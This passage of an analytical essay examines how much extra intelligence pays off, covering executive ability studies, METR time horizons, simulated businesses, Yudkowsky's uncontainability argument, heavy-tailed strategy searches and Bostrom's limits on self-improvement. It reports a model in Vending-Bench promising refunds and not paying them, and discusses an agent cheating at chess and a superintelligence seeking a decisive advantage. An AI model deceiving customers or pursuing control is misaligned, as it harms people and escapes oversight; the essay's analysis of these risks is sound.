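AI Impacts objects that a chaotic system doesn't necessarily lower the skill needed for the best possible result, because it is hard to find good rules of thumb and know when to use them. It argues that the marginal benefit of extra intelligence falls instead. Being a good chief executive could still take great ability, but being even cleverer would add little. If firms also have to trade off intelligence against something like charisma, that would explain the Swedish scores without reference to time horizons.

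Average scores also don't show how much better a cleverer chief executive performs. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the results of executives with different scores in similar firms. Barak and Edelman think it possible but unlikely that companies would do better with cleverer leaders, since firms that pay so much should already be hiring the people they need. This assumes that boards can recognise good leadership, but Barak and Edelman point out that success is hard to judge even in hindsight, as with Jack Welch of General Electric.

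The sorting of jobs into long-term and short-term is also open to dispute. A reader replied that scientists often pursue very long research programmes, while many executives focus on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for instance, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, and Grigori Perelman completed the proof years later.

### Does ability keep paying among the very able?

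The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, follows people who scored in the top 1 per cent on tests of reasoning at about age 13, a wide range that starts at an IQ of about 135. More than 25 years later, the top quarter of this group had more doctorates, patents and scientific publications than the bottom quarter, and were more likely to have high incomes. These results show no sign that ability stops mattering above some threshold.

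Most of these achievements are what Barak and Edelman call short-term, since others can judge a paper or a patent when it appears. Some participants did become leaders. About four decades after the tests, 2.3 per cent of the 1,650 participants surveyed were top executives at well-known companies, far more than in the general population. But that figure doesn't separate the effect of ability from the effects of the education and family advantages that often come with it.

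A Swedish study seems to point the other way. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) linked the army test scores of 59,000 men to their later earnings. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

Ability could still raise pay at levels where the average ability of earners plateaus. Suppose each extra point of ability raised everyone's pay by the same percentage, but one person in a thousand also received an enormous windfall unrelated to ability. The top 0.1 per cent of earners would then be mostly people of ordinary ability, even though ability raised pay by the same percentage at every level. The plateau may also be specific to Sweden or to the study's method. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found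 in similar records from Norway and Finland that average ability kept rising at the top of the pay scale.

### How long a task can AI complete?

AI systems can provide evidence from outside the human range. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon" by having people and models attempt the same tasks. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length, in skilled human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon reflects the difficulty of tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check.

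The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year, in less than two years.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their absolute length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured 27 hours could really be 12 or 62. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount.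 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

AI time horizons appear to be far shorter on real work than METR-style estimates suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these estimates with data on the research tasks that OpenAI and Google staff give to AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimated horizon of the leading models in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, while the companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, but when Naam matched the models, the estimates were still 33 and 41 times too long. The size of the gap is uncertain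 because he inferred the METR-style figures from a general index of AI capability, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

METR has also tested AI models on tasks that take judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models' evaluation designs had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

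These results fit Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI would be strongest where others can check the work. People still did better than the models, so the results don't show a ceiling on judgement. The models' weakness may instead come from their training. A model that learns by trial and error needs some of its attempts to succeed, and Barak and Edelman note that successes become exponentially rarer as the number of steps grows.

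### Simulated businesses

A computer may be able to check the result of a 27-hour task in seconds, but a business strategy written in an afternoon may take five years to test. Researchers use simulated businesses to test strategies faster. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an AI runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the first version it started with $500, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried once. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, often because it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered.

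A later version covers a simulated year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, so there was a lot of room for improvement even in a very simple business. Most of that improvement would come from ordinary competence, such as finding cheap suppliers and keeping track of orders. The test therefore measures consistency over thousands of steps more than foresight. The simulated world also has fixed rules, and past behavior has little lasting effect. Opus 4.6 saved money by promising customers refunds and not paying them, which would ruin a real shop's reputation.

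Real companies are harder to learn from because nobody can rerun them. Suppose AI chief executives made firms grow two percentage points a year faster, in an industry where a firm's annual growth typically varies by 30 points. Over five years, chance alone would still spread the firms' average growth rates by about 13 points. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 700 firms led by AI and 700 led by people to detect the difference.

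## How much better than known strategies can the best ones be?

Andon Labs could estimate what a good strategy would earn in Vending-Bench because its staff wrote the simulation's rules. We have no complete set of rules for selling snacks in a real city, and we can't list everything a shopkeeper might try. It is a rich domain in Yudkowsky's sense, because we can't search all its strategies and the rules we know don't let us easily rule out results. Both conditions depend on our intelligence, so a domain that is rich for us might be simple for a much smarter agent.

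Yudkowsky arranges domains on a spectrum from narrow to broad. The narrowest is noughts and crosses as a purely logical game, which has only 5,478 possible positions, few enough for a person to check them all. Logical chess is next, with far too many positions to search, but some facts still follow from its rules, such as that a king and a single bishop can never checkmate a lone king. Go has even more positions. It is followed by noughts and crosses played between people, where a player could distract or bribe the opponent, then the human brain, the internet and finally the real world, which contains all the others.

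On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds, and so can't predict precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who can't imagine all its plans. In the wider world she can contain it easily, because she knows it won't knock the board over. An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than us. The programs that beat KataGo played Go worse than human amateurs, but they won with a plan that KataGo's developers hadn't foreseen.

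In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that we don't, so we wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if we saw it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand the idea of running river water over the walls, but she wouldn't understand a drawing of an air conditioner, because she wouldn't know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools as it expands.

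### Why almost every real task might be rich

Yudkowsky's argument starts from how interconnected the world is. Carrying out a task involves bodies, machines and materials, each of which responds to many influences that the task's description leaves out. An agent that wants to win a real game of chess can look for a strong move, but it can also choose one that exploits this opponent's weaknesses, annoy her, offer her sweets, swap two pieces when she looks away, or tamper with the cameras so that she seems to have cheated. It might even get what it wanted from the win in another way. The list could go on indefinitely, and no known law rules out most of these options.

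Engineers have run into such options by accident. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One successful circuit worked as a radio, picking up a regular signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own. The algorithm could find designs that used the circuit's surroundings, although Bird and Layzell had only meant to search among circuits.

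A task's richness depends partly on the goal. Bribing an opponent is useless to someone who plays chess for enjoyment, and a firm that has to obey the law and keep its customers has fewer options than one that only has to make money this year. A goal that rules out more means leaves fewer ways to use the connections between things.

Yudkowsky's precise claim is also weaker than "almost every task is rich" suggests. He proposes that for nearly any superintelligence, we should put the chance that we can't contain it at one in three or higher. The exception is a device that can only report whether a mathematical statement has a proof. He offers this estimate as a rule for people who design safeguards, and a one in three chance of missing something is ample reason for them to be careful. But it is much weaker evidence about how much an agent would gain from more intelligence.

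### What richness leaves open

By one common estimate, about $10^{60}$ molecules are small enough to be drugs. Nobody can search them all or prove that none of them cures the common cold, so the problem meets both conditions. There might be a million cures among them, or one, or none. If there is only one, a laboratory that had tested a billion molecules a second since the Big Bang would have covered about $4 \times 10^{26}$ of them and would almost certainly not have found it. So richness means that we can't rule out much better strategies, but not that they exist or that anyone could find them with a worthwhile amount of effort.

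Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same abundance of options. He argues that when many variables interact in an open environment, the number of possible outcomes grows so fast that no physical computer could evaluate them all. He uses this against the fear that an AI with a fixed goal would find extreme ways to reach it. The argument does rule out perfect optimisation, but an agent can do far better than people without being perfect. Applegate, Cook and colleagues, for example, found the shortest route through 85,900 points without trying every route. The number of options therefore matters less than how much better the best options are than ordinary ones, and how well an agent can recognise them.

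### The best of many tries

Suppose an agent draws options at random, can tell exactly how good each one is, and keeps the best. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of $n$ options lies a little less than $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the average. But some quantities have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of options better than $x$ is

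$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $m$ is the smallest possible value. The best of $n$ options is roughly the value that one option in $n$ exceeds. Setting the formula equal to $1/n$ gives $x = m\,n^{1/\alpha}$, which for an exponent $\alpha$ of 2 is $m\sqrt{n}$.

| Options tried | Bell curve: best option, in standard deviations above average | The same, if the average is £100 and the standard deviation £15 | Heavy tail with exponent 2: best option, as a multiple of the smallest value |
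|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | £138 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | £158 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | £173 | 1,000 |

Trying a million options instead of 10,000 improves the best one by less than 10 per cent on the bell curve and tenfold on the heavy tail. Each extra try adds less than the one before in both cases, but returns diminish much more slowly on the heavy tail, so it is worth searching for much longer. Suppose each try costs a thousandth of a standard deviation on the bell curve, or a thousandth of the smallest value on the heavy tail. Expected profit is then highest after about 300 options on the bell curve and nearly 800,000 on the heavy tail.

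Quality can also have a hard maximum. In 1920 the physicist Albert Betz showed that an open wind turbine can't capture more than 16/27 of the energy in the wind, or about 59 per cent. Large modern turbines capture around 45 per cent at their best, so an agent couldn't raise that by more than about a third, however many designs it tried.

So far the agent has judged every option perfectly, which is rarely possible. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve and that the agent's estimates have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality. The option it rates highest is then, on average, only $\rho$ times as far above the mean as the true best. An agent with a correlation of 0.5 that chooses from a million options gets one about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, while an agent with perfect judgement gets one about 2.5 above it from only a hundred options. Doubling the correlation here helps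 more than having ten thousand times as many options, and judging options before trying them is a large part of what intelligence is used for.

### Which fields have heavy tails?

Nobody has measured the quality of all the possible strategies in any real field, because we see only the ones people have tried. Among those, some fields seem to have heavy tails. Of more than 21,000 American start-up financings from 2004 to 2013 studied by the investment firm Correlation Ventures, about 4 per cent returned at least ten times the money and about 0.4 per cent returned at least fifty times. Returns five times as large were ten times as rare, which implies an exponent of about 1.4, a heavier tail than the one in the table. In 1998 the physicist Sidney Redner found an exponent of about 2 among the most cited scientific papers. Ord compared more than a hundred health programmes in poor countries and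 found that the best did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one.

These figures probably overstate what a clever agent could gain. In Salganik's music market experiment, the same songs fared differently in separate groups of listeners because listeners copied one another. Start-ups and papers can also become popular because they are already popular, so a heavy tail of success need not reflect a heavy tail of quality that anyone could have seen beforehand. Measurement error inflates extreme estimates, so the best health programme is probably good but not quite as good as it looks. Every tail also has an upper limit. For example, no company can be worth more than the whole economy.

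Still, tails generally seem heaviest where one success can spread to many people at little cost, as with software, medicines and scientific ideas. They seem thin, or end at a known ceiling, where a physical law sets the maximum, as with turbines, or where each extra unit of output takes extra work, as with delivery routes. A more intelligent agent could therefore gain little from planning a delivery route but a great deal from choosing which company to start, provided it could tell good ideas from bad ones.

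### Is human intelligence already close to its best?

Even a heavy tail of better strategies is no use to an agent that can't get much better at finding them. François Chollet suggested in March 2026 that there might be little room for such improvement. In reasoning that Noahpinion quotes at length, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio that measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into understanding. He thinks this ratio has an upper limit and that clever people are already fairly close to it. Machines will have more speed and memory, but he argues that people can get most of those benefits from external tools.

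The limit is real, since no learner can use data more efficiently on average than Solomonoff's. But how close a learner comes to it depends on the pattern. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote in answer to an earlier essay of Chollet's, uses the example of a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time. An eighteenth-century rule known as Laplace's rule of succession says that after $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the chance of another head is

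$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

We can score forecasters by how many bits they trail someone who knew the 73 per cent figure from the start. Over 200 tosses, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent falls about 32 bits behind, and one who uses Laplace's rule falls only about 3 behind. For a coin like this, the simple rule does almost as well as a perfect learner. But if the tosses repeat the sequence head, tail, tail for ever, the rule settles on a one in three chance of heads because it ignores the order of the tosses. It then falls about 0.9 bits further behind anyone who sees the pattern on every toss.

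A learner can therefore be nearly perfect on one kind of pattern and very poor on another. People do well on the patterns they can see, and they have no direct way to count the ones they miss. Alex Towell makes this argument in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Human working memory holds only about seven items, so a person can write down 500 variables in a notebook but can't relate them all at once. In his view, evolution made people efficient at the problems their ancestors faced, which didn't include working out a protein's shape from the interactions of all its parts.

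His main example, AlphaFold, doesn't quite refute Chollet, because it learned from more than 100,000 measured protein structures and so isn't an especially efficient learner. Chollet could also reply that it is one of the external tools people have built. But that reply gives up most of what the conjecture seemed to imply. If external tools include AI systems that find patterns no person can follow, then people may be near the limit of the ratio while enormous gains remain in what they and their machines can achieve. Noah Smith suggests that much of nature may follow patterns too diffuse for anyone to state. He cites language, which linguists spent decades trying to reduce to rules before computers learned to write it from examples.

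Chollet's earlier essay also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances if brainpower were decisive, and that they don't. Yudkowsky answers that people are too alike for this to show much. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour any of the genes strongly. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and geniuses mostly have a slightly better version of the standard brain. He adds that the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket didn't show that no human would reach the Moon.

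No person could reinvent Go strategy alone and then beat the champions, but in 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. It could learn this way because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, which is not true of most of what people do.

### What experts leave undone

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala draws on research on human experts and finds no sign that people are close to the limits of prediction, though he accepts that those limits are real. People seem to become experts by learning which few features of a situation matter, which requires quick and clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters get this feedback and perform well, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly don't get it and improve much less with experience. When experts run through a situation in their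 heads, they typically handle about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is limited, whereas a machine could handle thousands.

His best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. Many of them spent only a few hours a day on it, so they can't have weighed vastly more facts. Some of the error that seemed irreducible to ordinary forecasters was therefore avoidable. But this compares the best people with typical people, so we can't use it to tell how much better than the best people a forecaster could be. The recent tie between AI systems and professional forecasters is more relevant to that question, but it is too early to say which side will pull ahead.

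Sotala also uses the study of mathematically precocious young people, and adds that gains from ability continue further up the range. Among people in the top quarter of the top 1 per cent for ability, 7.5 per cent held patents, compared with 19 per cent of a group selected at one in 10,000, although abler people also choose different careers.

He doubts that returns would start to fall sharply right at the level of intelligence humans happened to reach. The size of the birth canal, the energy a brain needs and the speed of nerve signals all limit human intelligence, but these limits are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. Sotala notes, though, that returns might have been diminishing all along, but slowly enough that larger brains remained worthwhile.

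### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, looks for evidence in the evolution of the human brain. Suppose a mutation let an early human do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking had been nearly worthless, natural selection would have favoured using the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system, and brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better mental methods increased the benefit of having a larger brain.

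The fourfold increase also counts against the view he calls the "intelligence fizzle", that each equal gain in ability takes exponentially more computation. Humans did not need brains a hundred times larger than a chimpanzee's to build cities. He sees no slowing of progress in the fossil record, where the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years and the next step, to modern humans, about 1.8 million.

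Those dates leave open the possibility that selection for intelligence grew stronger, which could have hidden falling returns. Yudkowsky thinks it could not have hidden much. A mutation that gives its carriers a small advantage $s$ spreads through the population with a probability of only about $2s$, and takes about

$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

generations to do so in a population of $N$. With 500,000 people, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage needs about 875 generations. One with a 0.1 per cent advantage needs about 26,000, or more than 600,000 years, and has only one chance in 500 of spreading at all. If improvements to the brain had become much less valuable to their carriers, evolution would nearly have stopped.

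If early humans mainly competed with one another for status and mates, a slightly cleverer person could gain a lot by outwitting rivals, even if the extra intelligence hardly helped with hunting or tools. In that case, human brains grew in an arms race, and their growth shows that intelligence helps against opponents rather than against nature. Yudkowsky concedes that competition for mates may have inflated the rewards of intelligence, and that brains have not grown recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger ones than ours.

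People with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed or wrote, so much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from culture, the knowledge that has accumulated over generations. An AI that can read what people have written would not have to rediscover this knowledge, but it would still depend on slow experiments, as people do, to learn anything new.

Another criticism is that engineers may have little room to improve on the brain. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an engineer with a background in neuroscience and deep learning calls rapid runaway improvement possible but unlikely, mainly because of efficiency. Good designs involve trade-offs, as when a heavier car is safer but burns more fuel. If the brain already strikes a nearly optimal balance, no rival design can beat it in every respect. Greater intelligence would then take more resources,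 such as energy, but could still be useful. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre can draw millions of times as much.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics now provides more direct evidence of room for improvement. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's AI, Claude, found the proof with his guidance, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long in the proof assistant Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

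A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI describes the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. People had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. Earlier in 2026, according to Noahpinion, an AI had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, and another proved the Unique Games Conjecture that autumn.

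For 167 years many of the best mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody could have shown beforehand that a proof could be found. On this task, the best possible performance was above the best human performance. These results also fit the idea that extremely rare options can still be worth finding. For example, one counterexample is enough to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, but there are infinitely many candidates.

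It is harder to say how much of the success came from intelligence and how much from the quantity of work. A computer can run many attempts at once, which is like drawing more options rather than judging them better. Alpöge also recalls, in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he steered the approach until late on, when Claude got well ahead of him. The proof they released was far from the best one, too. A version posted five days later, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also checked, had about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 as many. Famous problems that AI has tried and failed to solve also don't make the news.

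### Tasks that nobody can check quickly

Mathematics is an unusually good place to look for rare, excellent options because Lean can distinguish sound proofs from flawed ones almost without error. An agent can make thousands of bad attempts, discard the failures and learn from whatever works. A company that needs three years to find out whether a strategy is any good can try only ten in thirty years. If their quality follows a bell curve, the best of the ten will be only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and luck will make it hard to tell which one that was.

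Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan warned in their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but their warning is a reason not to treat the mathematical results as typical. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes, similarly thinks reasoning is close to godlike in mathematics, coding and most administrative work, where a checker can test the answers. But he thinks most of what matters comes from complex systems where only contact with reality supplies new facts.

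The gap could mean that people are already near the ceiling on open-ended tasks, so AI has little left to gain, or that AI lacks practice. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) favour a version of the second explanation. They argue that some brain functions, such as monitoring one's own thinking, learning throughout life and understanding other people, strongly affect what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour, so training on records of behaviour misses them. They also find that benchmarks concentrate on abilities AI has already mastered, so nobody has measured the abilities it lacks very well.

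AI beat experienced professionals at persuasion, a fairly open-ended task, which counts against a low ceiling. But researchers could measure donations and changes of opinion within minutes, so persuasion is easier to practise than running a company. METR also found improvement in AI-designed evaluations, which suggests that judgement can get better but doesn't show by how much.

A better test would be whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to the others. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan agrees that people should watch for this, but he expects AI to learn how to handle unusual cases mainly by working inside real organisations, which would limit the speed of progress. If the skill does carry over, the room for improvement in mathematics is some evidence about business and government too. Otherwise, an agent would have to find better strategies in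 those fields through the same slow trials as everyone else, however good the best strategies might be.

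## When would an agent gain too little from making itself smarter?

An agent that wants to cure a disease can spend the next month doing laboratory work or becoming a better scientist. It should keep improving itself only while the next improvement would do more to find a cure than the laboratory work it would replace.

A simple model shows when to stop. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability $P_0$ today and could never do better than a ceiling of $P_{\max}$. Spending $c$ units on self-improvement raises its chance to

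$$P = P_{\max} - (P_{\max} - P_0)e^{-kc}$$

where $k$ measures how quickly spending closes the gap. When $k$ is 1, each unit closes 63 per cent of whatever gap remains. If success is worth $V$ and each unit costs $C$, another unit adds value at the rate $kV(P_{\max}-P_0)e^{-kc}$. Setting this equal to $C$ gives the best amount to spend:

$$c^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{k(P_{\max}-P_0)V}{C}$$

If the formula gives a negative number, the agent should spend nothing. The table is for an agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time today, with $k$ equal to 1 and a unit cost of £5.

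| Ceiling | Value of success | Units to buy | Chance of success afterwards | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | £100 | 1.39 | 75% | £8.07 |
| 62% | £100 | 0 | 60% | £0 |
| 62% | £10,000 | 3.69 | 61.95% | £177 |

An agent that follows this rule stops improving itself once it is within $C/(kV)$ of the ceiling. With £100 at stake, that distance is 5 percentage points, so an agent 20 points below the ceiling closes three quarters of the gap, and an agent 2 points below it shouldn't start. With £10,000 at stake, the distance is only 0.05 points, so the second agent should close nearly all of its gap. A low ceiling therefore stops an agent from improving only when the stakes are modest or the agent has already reached the ceiling.

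High stakes matter less if each improvement costs more than the last. Suppose the agent can halve its 2-point gap for £5, but each further halving costs 90 times as much as the one before. With £10,000 at stake, the first halving is worth £100, and the second would be worth £50 but cost £450. The agent should stop after the first unless more than £90,000 is at stake.

### When to stop thinking

The same rule applies to thinking about a single decision. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats each step of a program's search as a decision, like an action in the world. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final choice minus the cost of the computing, including any later computations that would sensibly follow. Thinking that could never change the choice is worth nothing,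 however much the agent learns from it. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

Suppose a shop owner's old supplier delivers on time half the time. A new supplier delivers on time either one time in three or two times in three, and the owner thinks both are equally likely. An on-time delivery is worth £100 to her, and looking up one of the new supplier's past deliveries costs 50p. Knowing the new supplier's true rate would be worth £8.33 on average. Her best plan is to keep looking up deliveries until she has found two more on-time than late, or two more late than on-time. This takes 3.6 look-ups and costs £1.80 on average, and it raises the average value of her choice by £5. If each look-up cost more than £2.78, she should choose without looking anything up.

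*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves a general limit on how much thinking is worthwhile. Under the best plan, the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the shop owner, that limit is between 16 and 17 look-ups.

They also showed that an agent that considers only the next computation tends to stop too early, because changing its mind often takes several. After the owner finds one on-time delivery, one more look-up can't give her a reason to change her choice, but two late deliveries in a row would. If she considered only the next look-up each time, she would stop after one and gain £2.28 after costs instead of £3.20.

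The gains from self-improvement can be just as lumpy. If completing a chain of 100 steps is worth £100, raising the success rate per step from 90 to 91 per cent is worth about half a penny, while raising it from 90 to 99 per cent is worth nearly £37. An agent that weighed each percentage point separately might never start improving itself. The stopping formula avoids this only because its curve is steepest at the start.

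A program that chooses its computations well can also get by with much less computing. Russell and Wefald's Othello program beat a standard search program that judged positions in the same way, while examining far fewer positions. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, Russell tested an improved version against a standard program that searched six moves deep. The improved version won six of eight games and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with the standard program's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show which program was stronger, and the count of positions leaves out the time spent choosing them. But the sixtyfold reduction came from directing the search better, with no improvement in how the program judged a position.

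### Which goals reward improvement?

The same agent may have good reason to improve for one goal and none for another.

| Situation | Example | Does more intelligence pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Success is already near the ceiling | Choosing a wedding date from rain records | Little, because a careful person already gets the best result |
| The result has to wait for physical events | Testing a drug that prevents dementia | Little, once the trial is well designed, because patients age no faster |
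| Someone else sells the skill | Winning chess games against people | Little, because a cheap phone can do it |
| The agent faces the same task many times | Placing thousands of bets with a small edge | A lot, because small gains multiply |
| Rivals are improving too | Trading shares | Often, because an agent that stands still falls behind |
| The stakes are very high | Preventing a disaster | A lot, even if the possible gain in probability is small |
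| New methods may exist | Searching for a proof or a medicine | Possibly a great deal, because nobody knows how good the best method is |

An agent that can buy expertise can have much less to gain from improving itself. In the model, an agent with £100 at stake, whose chance of success cannot exceed 80 per cent, gains £8.07 from self-improvement. If it instead pays an expert £3 to raise its chance of success from 60 to 74 per cent, it gains £11 after the fee, and further self-improvement would add only about 9p. The agent still needs enough judgement to recognise a good expert, and it depends on the expert being honest.

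Waiting can also give an agent a reason to improve itself. An agent that has to wait a year for mice to grow old gains little on that project from being smarter, but it may have nothing better to do in the meantime than improve itself for other projects.

### Bostrom's exceptions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many different agents would want to become more intelligent, because better reasoning helps with almost any goal. However, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) also describes conditions under which an agent might not want to.

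Some improvements don't help with the agent's goals. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance that it will stay dry. A bookmaker could sell her a bet on each outcome for 60p, each paying £1 if it wins. She would pay £1.20 and always get back £1. Correcting her probabilities would protect her, but Bostrom points out that someone who never bets, or never meets such a bookmaker, loses little by leaving them as they are and may even save effort.

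An agent may also gain too little from making itself smarter if it has reliable advisers, or if acquiring, storing and using knowledge takes too many resources. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain, and an animal that never moves again has much less use for it.

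In standard decision theory, free information can't make an agent worse off, because the agent can always ignore it. Bostrom notes that this assumes nobody else can see what the agent knows, and that the agent values knowledge only for its usefulness. If a robber knows that a shop assistant doesn't have the code to the safe, he has no reason to threaten her for it, so learning the code could put her in danger. Someone who wants to enjoy a detective novel would rather not know the ending.

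An agent may also improve itself less if it cares little about the distant future, if its goal can be fully satisfied, or if it doesn't trust an upgraded version of itself to keep the same goals. But a satisfiable goal reliably limits self-improvement only when the agent has a better use for its resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could go on gathering resources to keep checking that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent would continue if it had nothing better to do with its resources. In the stopping model, this corresponds to a cost $C$ close to zero, which makes even a tiny gain worth having.

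At the other extreme, Bostrom describes an agent with fairly unlimited ambitions that could become the first superintelligence. If that gave it a decisive advantage over everyone else, it could shape the future of the Earth and use resources far beyond it, so $V$ would be enormous and the agent would value self-improvement very highly. But this assumes that intelligence helps enough in contests with other people and machines to win a decisive advantage. If it helped very little, an agent could reach the ceiling and still be unable to take control.

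### One improvement, many goals

The stopping model gives the agent a single goal, but an improvement in intelligence helps with many kinds of task. Suppose an agent has 100 goals, each worth £100 and each with a 60 per cent chance of success that more intelligence could raise to at most 62 per cent. No single goal would justify any spending on intelligence, but together they justify 3.69 units, the same as one goal worth £10,000, because the agent pays for the improvement once and it helps with all 100 goals. Three such goals would be enough to justify some improvement.

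The argument holds only if one improvement helps with all the goals. If each goal needs a separate upgrade, the agent again faces 100 separate decisions, and in each one the upgrade isn't worth the resources. So an agent with many small goals has a strong reason to improve its general abilities but only a weak reason to specialize.

Improvement can also raise the ceiling. A cleverer planner may earn the money for a tent, and a cleverer scientist may build an instrument that supplies better data. For the agent with a 62 per cent ceiling and £100 at stake, the first unit of improvement costs £5 and directly adds only £1.26, a loss of £3.74. But if that unit also led the agent to invent an instrument that raised the ceiling to 90 per cent, it would buy another 1.75 units, reach 85 per cent and gain about £15 after paying for them. The first unit is therefore worth buying if the chance of inventing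 the instrument is more than about one in four.

The calculation leaves out the cost and time of building the instrument, which may be the larger obstacles. Still, an agent that treated today's ceiling as permanent would stop too early whenever it had a reasonable chance of raising it.

### When improvement speeds up improvement

A smarter agent may also be better at making itself smarter, which would reduce the resources needed for each further gain in intelligence. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says that AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but that this effect will be smaller than people might imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns. He thinks AI will keep getting smarter quickly while other factors, such as the speed of experiments, limit what it can achieve.

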